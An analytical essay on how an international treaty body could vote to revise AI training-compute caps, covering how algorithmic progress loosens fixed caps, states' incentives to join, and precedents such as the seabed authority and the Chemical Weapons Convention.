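# Voting rules for an international body that revises AI compute limits

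## Why compute limits need revising and what delay costs

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of calculation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well on its training data. This calculation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. A cap might, for example, ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by twenty-four zeros. Several researchers and advocacy groups want governments to set such a cap by international treaty. They fear that very capable AI systems could escape human control or help someone build a weapon, and they want to keep AI development below the level where that becomes likely.

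As of December 2026, no treaty limits AI compute, and no international body has the power to set or change such a limit. A treaty would need a body with that power, because engineers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of computation, so a fixed cap permits stronger systems every year. Someone has to lower the cap, and if a group of sovereign states does it, they need a rule for deciding. Some existing organisations act by consensus, adopting a text when no member formally objects, and others by a qualified majority such as two thirds. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, combines an overall majority with separate majorities in two groups of states. The International Monetary Fund weights votes largely by economic size, and five powers hold a veto in the UN Security Council. None of these bodies regulates anything that changes as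 fast as AI, so their experience applies only in part.

### Why the drafts count operations

Treaty drafters worry about a model's capability, meaning what it can do, but compute, the total count of operations, measures only the effort that went into it. The link between the two is empirical. Over many generations of models, developers who used more compute got models that predicted text better, and better prediction has tended to bring new abilities. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) bases its case for regulating by compute on them and adds some practical reasons. A developer can calculate the compute of a run before starting it. One Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOP) in a week at full speed, so ten thousand of them would pass 10^24 FLOP in under four days. The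 company that owns the data centre can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's methods. A developer who cuts compute to stay under a limit will also generally end up with a weaker model.

Capability tests lack these advantages. Testers can't run them until a model is at least partly trained. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, adds that the science of such tests is immature and that changing a prompt's wording can shift the results significantly.

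Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators use a compute threshold as an initial filter to pick out models for closer inspection, and advised against letting it alone determine what a developer must do. The European Union's AI Act fits that advice. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the developer may try to rebut the presumption. A treaty cap bans the training run without any closer inspection. An error in the number therefore does more harm in a treaty than in a domestic filter, whether the error lets a dangerous model through or forbids a harmless one.

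Drafters also have to decide which operations count. Developers first pretrain a model on text and then improve it by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In 2024 Heim and Koessler proposed counting pretraining alone, partly because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent more operations. That advice is now outdated. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text, does not depend on reinforcement learning. Three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Radar Digital's summary of Kaplan's data. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone could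 push developers into heavier reinforcement learning. A compute cap that ignored reinforcement learning would have the same weakness.

There is no agreement on where to set the first limit. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, some of them bans and others triggers for oversight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prohibit AI far beyond human ability, sets the ban at 10^24 FLOP in the *Summary* of its draft agreement.

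### How a fixed cap loosens

Developers can raise capability by spending more compute or by using more efficient algorithms, as Barnett (2025), a MIRI researcher, puts it. A cap limits compute, but algorithms can still improve. In 2012 a program called AlexNet set a new standard at sorting photographs into categories. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 engineers could match it with one forty-fourth of the compute. A limit just high enough to allow AlexNet in 2012 would by 2019 have allowed the equivalent of forty-four times as much training with 2012 algorithms, without any violation or amendment.

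The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let g be the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, so that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. A model that took C operations on the day the cap came into force takes C / g^(D/12) operations D months later. Conversely, a developer who uses the full C operations D months later gets what would once have cost C × g^(D/12). So after a delay of D months a fixed cap permits training worth

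g^(D/12)

times as much as when the members set it. To restore the original strictness, they must divide the cap by that same factor.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of about 6 for g, with a range from 1 to 50. An earlier study, covering 2012 to 2023, found about 3. MIRI's newer *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a gain of 16 to 60 times a year in recent models and forecasts about 20 for the year ahead, with a range from 2 to 200.

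| Delay | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 12 months | 3 | 6 | 20 |

With a cap of 10^24 FLOP and a g of 6, if the members act a year late, developers can train the equivalent of a 6 × 10^24 FLOP run, and restoring the original limit means cutting the cap to about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If they act thirty days late, the slippage is 16 per cent, which is trivial next to the uncertainty in g. A year's delay matters at all three rates, while a month's delay hardly matters at the two lower ones.

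The figures in the last column are disputed. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, objected in a comment on the forum copy of the *Catch-Up* post that the result depends on a few models whose makers had used large amounts of compute to make up for poor algorithms. The objection matters for a cap because the right baseline is what a competent developer could have done on the day the limit took effect, and a wasteful model makes later gains look bigger than they were. But negotiators who chose their limit based on what a wasteful model could do would still see the larger gains, because competent developers would soon do much better under the same limit.

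The value of g may also not stay constant. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets an outside assessment of Anthropic as showing that the company's progress is already at least twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to the research. If algorithmic efficiency also improved twice as fast, each year would bring two years of gains, and a g of 6 would become 36 because the gains multiply.

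For low caps, such as 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP, estimates of g may instead overstate how quickly the limit loosens, because they mostly reflect models near the frontier. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs, or even make them worse, and help only as compute grows. Ho and colleagues raise the same possibility but lacked the data to test it. MIRI's draft would also restrict research into methods that would sharply cut the compute needed for very capable systems. If states could enforce this restriction, it would lower g and slow the loosening between revisions.

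One compute threshold is already out of date. In October 2023, a US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler judged in 2024 that probably no existing model exceeded this threshold. Yet according to Radar Digital's report of a post by Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set performance records. A reporting rule aimed at models beyond the 2023 frontier would have missed them.

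*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. His answer is fair, and the formula can be used to estimate how long it might hold. A cap of 10^24 is a hundred times lower than 10^26, a gap that better algorithms would close in a little over two and a half years at a g of 6, or about a year and a half at a g of 20. A low initial cap therefore gives a slow voting rule more time, but the rule's speed still matters.

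### From a finding to a binding number

A revision passes through five stages: a technical finding, a proposal, a notice period, a decision and entry into force. The revision delay is the time from the finding until the new cap takes effect. It is slightly shorter than D in the formula, which starts on the last day the old cap was right.

The treaty organisation's technical body, made up of expert staff, must establish that the cap now permits more than it should. MIRI's draft allows these staff to test new models under secure conditions for this purpose. The work is slow and error-prone. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress and found that their index would detect it within two to three months, but when they simulated no change, the index gave a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. The non-profit evaluator METR reports in the title of its latest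 results (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities "are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to ...".

Access to company data is a further source of delay that no voting rule can shorten. Anthropic gave evaluators access to its internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. An international technical body would be asking American and Chinese companies for similar data with experts from the other country on its staff.

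**Proposal.** Someone then turns the finding into a new number. In principle, the new cap is the old cap divided by g^(D/12). In practice, the range for g runs from 1 to 50, which allows almost any answer, including no change. The voting rule does not determine how long this step takes, but it does affect the number. If staff know that one sceptical government can stop a revision, they have a strong incentive to propose a cut that government will tolerate. Any part of the cut they leave out leaves the cap too high, just as delay does. For example, if the cap has loosened sixfold and the members only halve it, it is still three times too high.

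Governments need a notice period to study a proposal and instruct their delegates. The treaty sets the length of this period regardless of the majority required. The Montreal Protocol, for example, requires six months' notice before a vote on tightening its limits, and normally another six months pass before the result binds. On that timetable, a revision takes a year even if every member agrees at once, and at a g of 6 the cap loosens sixfold in that time.

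The voting rule affects delay mainly at the decision stage, because it determines how many governments must agree and whether any one of them can block a change. In a simple model, members meet every M months and a proposal has the same chance p of passing at each meeting. The proposal fails (1 − p)/p times on average before it passes, and each failure adds M months. With yearly meetings and a 50% chance of passing, the average extra wait is twelve months. With a 90% chance, it is about six weeks. The model treats votes as independent, but a government that refuses once will often refuse again, so the average wait for a contested cut is probably longer.

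When a vote to revise the limit fails, the old number stays in force and becomes looser in effect as training methods improve. Members who prefer a looser cap can therefore get one by doing nothing. This is unusual among treaty limits; a fixed pollution quota, for example, does not loosen merely because the parties failed to meet.

The treaty text also sets how long a decision takes to enter into force, and the important choice is whether decisions bind members automatically or need national ratification. Ratification requires another vote in each legislature under its own rules, which can add years. A fast majority rule in the assembly saves little time if ratification follows.

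Most of the pressure will be to lower the limits, but some will be to raise them. Heim and Koessler list three reasons to raise a threshold: regulators may learn that models above it pose little risk, society may get better at coping with them, or cheaper chips may bring so many small developers under it that oversight becomes unmanageable. A treaty could require more votes to raise the cap than to lower it, since a mistaken cut is easier to undo than the development of a dangerous model.

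Making a compute cap adjust automatically would not remove the need for votes. Heim and Koessler discuss a threshold tied to the highest-compute model of the day, or set at a tenth of that model's compute. This can work for a reporting duty but not for a ban, because no legal run can exceed the cap, so the cap would have nothing to follow. A schedule that cut the cap by a fixed percentage each year could run on its own, but somebody would still have to correct it if g turned out to be 3 or 20 instead of 6.

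### How often proposals would review the cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is one of the oldest draft treaties with a timetable for revising compute limits, and its timetable is the most explicit. States would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP (the Moratorium Threshold) and regulate those above 10^21 FLOP (the Danger Threshold). Under Article III, the parties would meet in Geneva one year after the treaty enters into force, and at least once a year after that, to review the Moratorium Threshold. According to the article, the limit needs review because dangerous systems "will require fewer computing resources over time" as algorithms and other factors improve.

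Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to review the threshold much more often, at least every couple of months and perhaps more frequently if algorithms or hardware improved faster. They wrote in 2024 about the US order, under which the Secretary of Commerce could update the threshold after consulting a few other officials. The European Commission has a similar power under the AI Act. Neither process requires a vote among governments with opposed interests, and a conference of states is unlikely to act as quickly. Under MIRI's proposal, a technical body updates thresholds as needed, subject to a veto by the states on the Executive Council, and a conference reviews the whole agreement every three years.

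A long interval between reviews can loosen the cap as much as a bad voting rule does. A finding that arrives the week after a yearly conference waits almost a year for the next one, and at a g of 6 the cap loosens nearly sixfold in that time. If the body met every two months, the cap would loosen by only about 35 per cent while a finding that just missed a meeting waited for the next.

Miotti's draft provides for yearly review but does not specify a majority, a quorum, or what happens if one party objects. Each year, the parties "review" the threshold under Article III and "discuss possible changes" to it under Article X. Article VI makes a future international agency responsible for adjusting both numbers, and allows it to lift the moratorium if it obtains compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI safely. However, the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith towards creating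 that agency.

The gap matters because the default rule in general treaty law is the slowest. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, an amendment does not bind a party that has not agreed to it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A lower cap would then bind only the states that accepted it, while the others went on training up to the old one. Few states that feared falling behind would accept on those terms. Miotti offered the text as a template, which may leave such details to negotiators, but the missing clause determines whether the cap will still limit training in any meaningful way after three or four years.

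### Speed and participation

Two tests apply to any rule that might fill the gap. One is speed, or how long the rule takes to produce a revision, which the formula converts into a loosening factor. A rule that regularly delivers a new cap within a few months keeps the loosening modest at the lower estimates of g, but one that takes two years lets the cap loosen ninefold when g is 3 and thirty-six-fold when g is 6.

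Participation means whether the states that matter would join under a voting rule and stay after losing a vote. For a compute cap, those are the states that hold most of the advanced chips and develop most of the strongest models, at present the United States and China. Miotti's draft could enter into force without either of them, sixty days after any two countries ratified, and would then restrain almost nobody who could train a dangerous model. Members could also leave by giving six months' notice and stating that extraordinary events had jeopardised their supreme interests. A leading state that lost a vote on a lower cap could therefore leave before the cap bound it, if the notice and entry periods for a new cap together ran as long as the Montreal Protocol's. A rule that makes it easier for other members to outvote the United States or China can change the cap faster, but it gives both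 governments less reason to sign.

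## Why a powerful state accepts or refuses a voting rule

A state that joins a compute treaty gives up some freedom to train models, and in return its rivals give up some of theirs. It also accepts that other members may later change the cap against its wishes. Joining makes sense if the gain from restraining others exceeds the cost of the state's own restraint plus the expected cost of being outvoted. Let G be the gain, R the cost of the state's own restraint, q the chance of losing a vote that matters, and L the loss when that happens. The state joins if

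G − R − qL > 0

Suppose G is 30, R is 20 and L is 40. Before any vote, membership is worth G − R = 10. If the state has a 20 per cent chance of being outvoted, its expected loss is 8, so it joins for an expected net gain of 2. If the chance is 30 per cent, the expected loss is 12 and the state stays out, since joining would leave it 2 worse off on average. The state breaks even at 25 per cent, where the expected loss is 10.

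A veto reduces q to zero. That is why the great powers insisted on one in the UN Security Council, and why the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American plan for controlling atomic energy that allowed no veto over punishments. But a veto also reduces G. If the United States has one, China will want one too, and either can then keep an outdated cap in force for both. If these deadlocks cut G from 30 to 26, membership is worth 6 to the state, however often the other members disagree with it.

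| Chance of being outvoted | Value under majority rule | Value with vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 6 |
| 10% | 6 | 6 |
| 20% | 2 | 6 |
| 30% | −2 | 6 |

With these numbers, a government that expects to lose fewer than one in ten important votes is better off without the vetoes. If deadlocks pushed G below 20, the treaty would not be worth joining even with a veto. That could happen quickly, because a single year of deadlock can loosen the cap sixfold.

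G also depends on whether the others comply. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. In the example, a government that thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of the rival complying should count G as 24. Membership is then worth 4 before counting the risk of being outvoted, and a 10 per cent chance of that reduces its value to zero. At 60 per cent confidence G is 18, which is less than R, and no voting rule can make the treaty attractive.

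Wagman proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the amount of research AI systems do on their own to develop AI, and on which development steps must slow or pause when those signs appear. This would lower q, since a state that has already agreed to the trigger has less to fear from a later vote. Someone would still have to decide whether a sign had appeared.

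A right to leave lowers L. If the state can leave after a defeat and lose 15 instead of 40, then even a 30 per cent chance of being outvoted leaves it 5.5 ahead. But its rival can leave too, so everyone's G is less secure. Japan used its right to leave the International Whaling Commission in 2019, after members refused to allow commercial whaling again.

A small state with no frontier developers could stay out and still benefit from American and Chinese restraint. The United States and China lack that option, because neither is likely to restrain itself while the other's companies train freely. For these two governments, the realistic alternative to membership is a treaty that restrains neither of them.

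### What the theory predicts

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out the basic trade-off by asking how citizens would choose a constitution. Any voting rule short of unanimity lets other people pass decisions that harm a citizen. Buchanan and Tullock call this harm the external cost. It falls as the required majority grows and reaches zero at unanimity, when nothing can pass without his consent. Reaching agreement also takes time and effort, which they call the decision cost. It rises with the required majority, and steeply near unanimity, because each holdout can then demand concessions for his vote. The best rule has the lowest total of the two costs. That rule need not be a simple majority, and citizens would want larger majorities for decisions that could hurt them badly.

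Suppose a state puts the external cost at 12 under a simple majority, 8 under a two-thirds majority and zero under unanimity, and the decision cost at 2, 4 and 15. The totals are 14, 12 and 15, so it prefers the two-thirds rule. With a compute cap, the decision cost also includes the danger from models that developers train while the members argue. If this triples the decision cost, the totals become 18, 20 and 45, and the state prefers a simple majority. The case for an easier vote is stronger when a cap loosens faster.

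Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choosing a rule can't foresee which side of later votes they will be on, so they can agree on one that serves everyone reasonably well on average. The American and Chinese governments can foresee their side fairly well. The United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 per cent, according to a UN scientific panel report summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Any cut in the cap would fall mainly on these two countries, whereas a member without frontier developers gives up almost nothing by voting for one. The two groups would therefore expect very different losses under the same voting rule.

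*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), by the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal, applies similar reasoning to states. Three of its sixteen conjectures about how states design institutions concern control over collective decisions: each member has less control as membership grows, control becomes more unequal when some members contribute much more than others, and states keep more individual control when they are unsure how the institution's decisions will affect them.

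These conjectures imply different voting rules for a compute cap. A treaty open to every country would point towards majority voting with no special rights, but the concentration of compute points towards extra power for the United States and China. Uncertainty also points towards extra power for them, because estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary so widely that neither government can know how deep a cut the technical body will propose in three years.

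Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal also expect states to handle uncertainty with flexibility, such as escape clauses that let a member temporarily suspend its obligations. Trade agreements can survive this because a temporary tariff can be removed. A temporary escape from a compute cap is much more dangerous because a developer could use it to train a model that would still exist after the escape ended. Their theory also assumes that governments care a lot about future cooperation. A government that expected AI to give it a lasting lead within a few years would care much less.

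Many international organisations decide by unanimity even though it is slow. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006), Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli argue that they do so because no outside authority can force an outvoted state to comply. The state will comply only if it expects to gain more from continued cooperation than from breaking the rule. In their basic model, members who value the future highly enough should use the majority rule they would choose if a court could enforce it. Otherwise they should use unanimity, because then no member has to carry out a decision it voted against.

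A simplified version of this test shows that it is harder to keep a state in a treaty than to get it to join. Take the state that joined at a 20 per cent chance of being outvoted, and suppose the members hold one important vote a year. Its membership is worth 2 a year on average. Then it loses a vote, and complying would cost it 40. If it breaks the rule, the others end the agreement the following year. Let δ be the weight it gives next year's benefits relative to this year's. It complies only if

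40 ≤ 2 × δ / (1 − δ)

which requires δ to be at least about 0.95. A government that valued next year at 90 per cent of this year would have been right to join and would also be right to break the rule at its first defeat. Other members, knowing this, would discount its promise from the start.

Maggi and Morelli's basic model treats members as alike and lets their preferences vary from one proposal to the next, so a member that loses today has a good chance of winning next time. With a compute cap, the same two states would probably lose again and again. The model also depends on members being able to see whether others comply, which is difficult if a developer can hide a training run. Both differences make majority decisions harder to enforce than in the model. But the model also assumes that doing nothing is equally harmful each year, while a compute cap that nobody revises gets weaker.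 That makes unanimity worse than the model suggests, so the theory doesn't clearly favor either rule for AI.

*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014), by the law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, surveys the rules in use and finds all of them unsatisfactory. Posner and Sykes attribute this less to great-power politics than to the difficulty of designing a rule that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests. Ordinary votes don't reflect how much each member cares about the outcome. Suppose ten members would each gain 2 from a cut in the compute limit and one would lose 40. The cut passes by ten votes to one, even though it leaves the members 20 worse off in total.

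Posner and Sykes propose quadratic voting as a theoretical remedy. Members buy votes at a price equal to the square of the number bought, so one vote costs 1 and ten votes cost 100. Each extra vote costs more than the last, so members buy votes roughly in proportion to how much they care. In the example, the objector would buy about twenty times as many votes as any one supporter, and twice as many as all ten together, so the cut would fail. Posner and Sykes do not expect governments to adopt this soon.

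Quadratic voting works well when there are many voters who each have little influence over the result. But in a body dominated by two rivals, each would have reason to bid according to what it expected the other to do. Governments would also have to put a money value on security risks. If they underrated the danger from a loose cap, that mistake would affect their bids and therefore the result.

### The seabed treaty

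Negotiators rewrote the voting rule of the International Seabed Authority to bring in one powerful state. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the Authority to manage mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction, where companies hoped to extract metals such as nickel and copper. Under the 1982 text, the Authority's executive body, a Council of 36 states, was to decide substantive matters by a two-thirds majority, a three-quarters majority or consensus, depending on the subject.

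President Reagan refused to sign the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Among other complaints, he said its decision-making process did not give the United States a role that reflected and protected its interests. His administration also objected to a review conference planned for fifteen years after commercial seabed mining began. If the conference could not reach consensus on changes to the mining rules, three quarters of the parties could adopt them, and the changes would bind every party once three quarters had ratified. Had the United States joined, it could have been bound by an amendment that the Senate had never approved. A majority vote on a compute cap would raise the same problem. Britain and West Germany also refused to sign, and other industrial states signed but did not ratify. The convention needed sixty ratifications to enter into force, and almost all of the first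 sixty came from developing countries.

In 1990 the UN Secretary-General opened informal talks to win over the industrial states, and in July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that changed the mining rules. The agreement guaranteed a Council seat to the state with the largest economy when the convention took effect, which meant the United States, if it joined. It also divided the Council into chambers. Four major consumers or importers of the minerals form the first, four of the largest investors in seabed mining form the second, and four major exporters form the third. The developing countries among the remaining members form the fourth. The Council first seeks consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds vote unless a majority in any chamber is opposed.

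This gave the United States much less than a veto. Its guaranteed seat is in the consumers' chamber, where it takes three of the four members to block a decision. The United States would need two other members to vote with it, and China, Japan and Russia have all held seats there. It would have more control over money, because decisions with financial consequences must follow the recommendations of a Finance Committee that decides matters of substance by consensus. The five largest contributors have guaranteed seats on that committee until the Authority can fund itself. The agreement also cancelled the review conference's power to bind states by a three-quarters majority.

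The concessions brought in most of the states that had held back. Germany joined in 1994, France, Japan and China in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate with the convention that October. Approving a treaty takes two thirds of the senators voting. The Senate's Foreign Relations Committee backed the convention in 2004 and again in 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, which was enough to defeat it. The United States still has not ratified, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law, outside the Authority.

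By 1994 the voting rule was no longer the main obstacle. Opponents in the Senate argued that the United States already enjoyed the convention's navigation rights under customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The negotiators had reduced q and L in the participation condition, but G was small for these senators because they thought the country already had most of it. By contrast, no customary law obliges China to limit its training runs, so an American government that wanted Chinese restraint would have to agree to something in return. It would also be under far more time pressure than it was over the seabed, which nobody mined commercially in the twelve years between the 1982 text and its revision.

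### What Washington and Beijing said in 2026

The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (28 September 2026) reported that the United States thinks they are not, and described China as "not opposed to international oversight" of AI within a UN framework. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a similar split at the UN in September 2025. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China supported a global framework and sided with developing countries that wanted a seat at the table.

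Relations between Trump and Xi brought some progress toward cooperation on AI. After visiting Beijing in May 2026, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Asked which ones, he said "standard guardrails". On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

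The Trump administration chose voluntary rules at home. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, Tanner and colleagues note. A government that won't require its own companies to get a licence is unlikely to let an international body ban their training runs.

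Tanner and colleagues also describe the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN invited all 193 member states. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. The dialogue has no power to make rules, and its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. At the Geneva session, the UN's scientific panel presented its first report. Its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The technical body in a compute treaty could not avoid making recommendations, because its job would include proposing the limit.

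Later in July China hosted the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organization in 2025, and Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to innovate together and build their own AI capacity. No Western country signed. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which experts saw the launch as more about optics than clear commitments. The United States promoted its own coalition, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supply chains for chips and AI. Thirty-four other countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach.

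Trump and Xi met again in Washington on 24 September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same week he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this position with Xi's.

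On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He added that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, The Straits Times reported.

Nine days later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle" the technology, and said the United States would not allow it. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, in *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), instead reported that he opposed "globalist" regulation. IANS's wording would also cover strict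 domestic rules, but on either wording he would refuse a binding international cap.

Xi met Trump the same afternoon. According to the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, and Trump listed superintelligence among the fields for closer cooperation. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami and that friction continued over American restrictions on advanced AI chips.

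The participation condition helps explain why these meetings produced an incident channel but no limits. Neither government can be outvoted in a channel, and neither gives up any training, so even a small gain makes it worthwhile. Trump sees restraint as a threat to American leadership, so in his view a compute cap would be a large loss for the United States. If he thinks R is larger than G, a veto won't change his answer, because it would only protect the United States inside a treaty he already considers a bad deal. A later president might value Chinese restraint more, and then the voting rule could decide whether the United States joined. Supporters would still need two thirds of the Senate, as they did for the seabed treaty.

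China's position is more open to international rules but also less specific. It has good reason to favour a cap, which would bind a rival with about five times its share of the largest AI supercomputers. But a cap might also stop Chinese developers from catching up, so it isn't clear whether China would benefit overall. Neither Xi, speaking in Shenzhen, nor the foreign ministry, in May, mentioned a limit on compute or a way of voting on one. Support for a UN framework also leaves the voting rule undecided, because China has one vote among 193 in the General Assembly but a veto in the Security Council.

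## Consensus

Consensus is the least risky rule for a government that fears being outvoted, because no decision passes over its formal objection. People often use "consensus" to mean unanimity, but silence counts differently under the two rules. Unanimity requires every member to vote yes, so an absent or undecided member can stop a decision. Under consensus nobody votes, and silence counts as agreement. A government that dislikes a text can let it pass and record its complaints afterwards.

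### How a chair reaches consensus

Much of the negotiation happens before the formal meeting. The chair talks to governments individually or in small groups, adjusts the text, and brings it to the full meeting once the remaining critics seem willing to stay quiet. The chair then proposes the decision and, if nobody objects, declares it adopted.

The secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC, 2025) advises that if a delegate sounds unhappy when the chair is about to declare consensus, the chair should stop and ask whether the delegate is formally objecting or only stating a position. If the objection is formal, the chair can't declare consensus, but can still ask the delegate's government to let the text pass with its reservation recorded in the meeting's report, suspend the meeting for more talks, or put the item off to a later session.

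In practice chairs have some discretion, because the climate convention does not define consensus. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) describes how differently they have used it. In Copenhagen in 2009, objections from six countries prevented the conference from formally adopting its main accord. A year later in Cancún, the Mexican president of the conference overruled Bolivia, declaring that "consensus does not mean unanimity". In Doha in 2012, the Qatari president ignored Russia's request to speak and gavelled a decision through. If a chair did that with a lower compute cap, over a Chinese or American objection, the two governments would disagree about whether the new cap was law.

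### The silence procedure and the Novichok listing

A silence procedure lets members adopt a proposal without meeting. The proposal is circulated with a deadline and passes unless a member objects in time. A government with no opinion can do nothing, but one that wants to stop the proposal must put its name to an objection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose 193 members include the United States, China and Russia, is the closest precedent for updating a technical control list in a security treaty among rivals. Under *Article XV*, a member sends a proposed change to the treaty's lists of chemicals to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's technical body. The head has 60 days to evaluate the proposal. The Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, has 90 days from receiving it to recommend adoption or rejection. If the Council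 recommends adoption, the change passes unless a member objects within another 90 days.

A single objection sends the proposal to the next session of the full Conference of the States Parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. An approved change normally binds every member 180 days after the OPCW announces it, without national ratification. Amending the treaty itself is much harder, because a majority of all members must vote yes, no member may vote no, and every state that voted yes must then ratify the amendment. To use the easier route, drafters of a compute treaty would have to put the cap in an annex.

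In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed and the treaty did not list. OPCW experts confirmed its identity in a report dated 12 April. On 16 October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals to Schedule 1, the treaty's strictest list. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the Council recommended the proposal on 14 January 2019 and that a member objected within the 90 days allowed for objections.

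That member was Russia, according to the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a report from a network of non-governmental groups. Russia had made its own proposal in November 2018 to list five families of chemicals. Many delegations accepted four of them but doubted that the fifth met the treaty's criteria, and the Council did not adopt the proposal in a February vote. Russia objected to the Western proposal on 9 April, and Burundi objected to the Council's decision on the Russian one the same day. Both proposals covered the Salisbury poison, so the remaining dispute was about which other chemicals to list.

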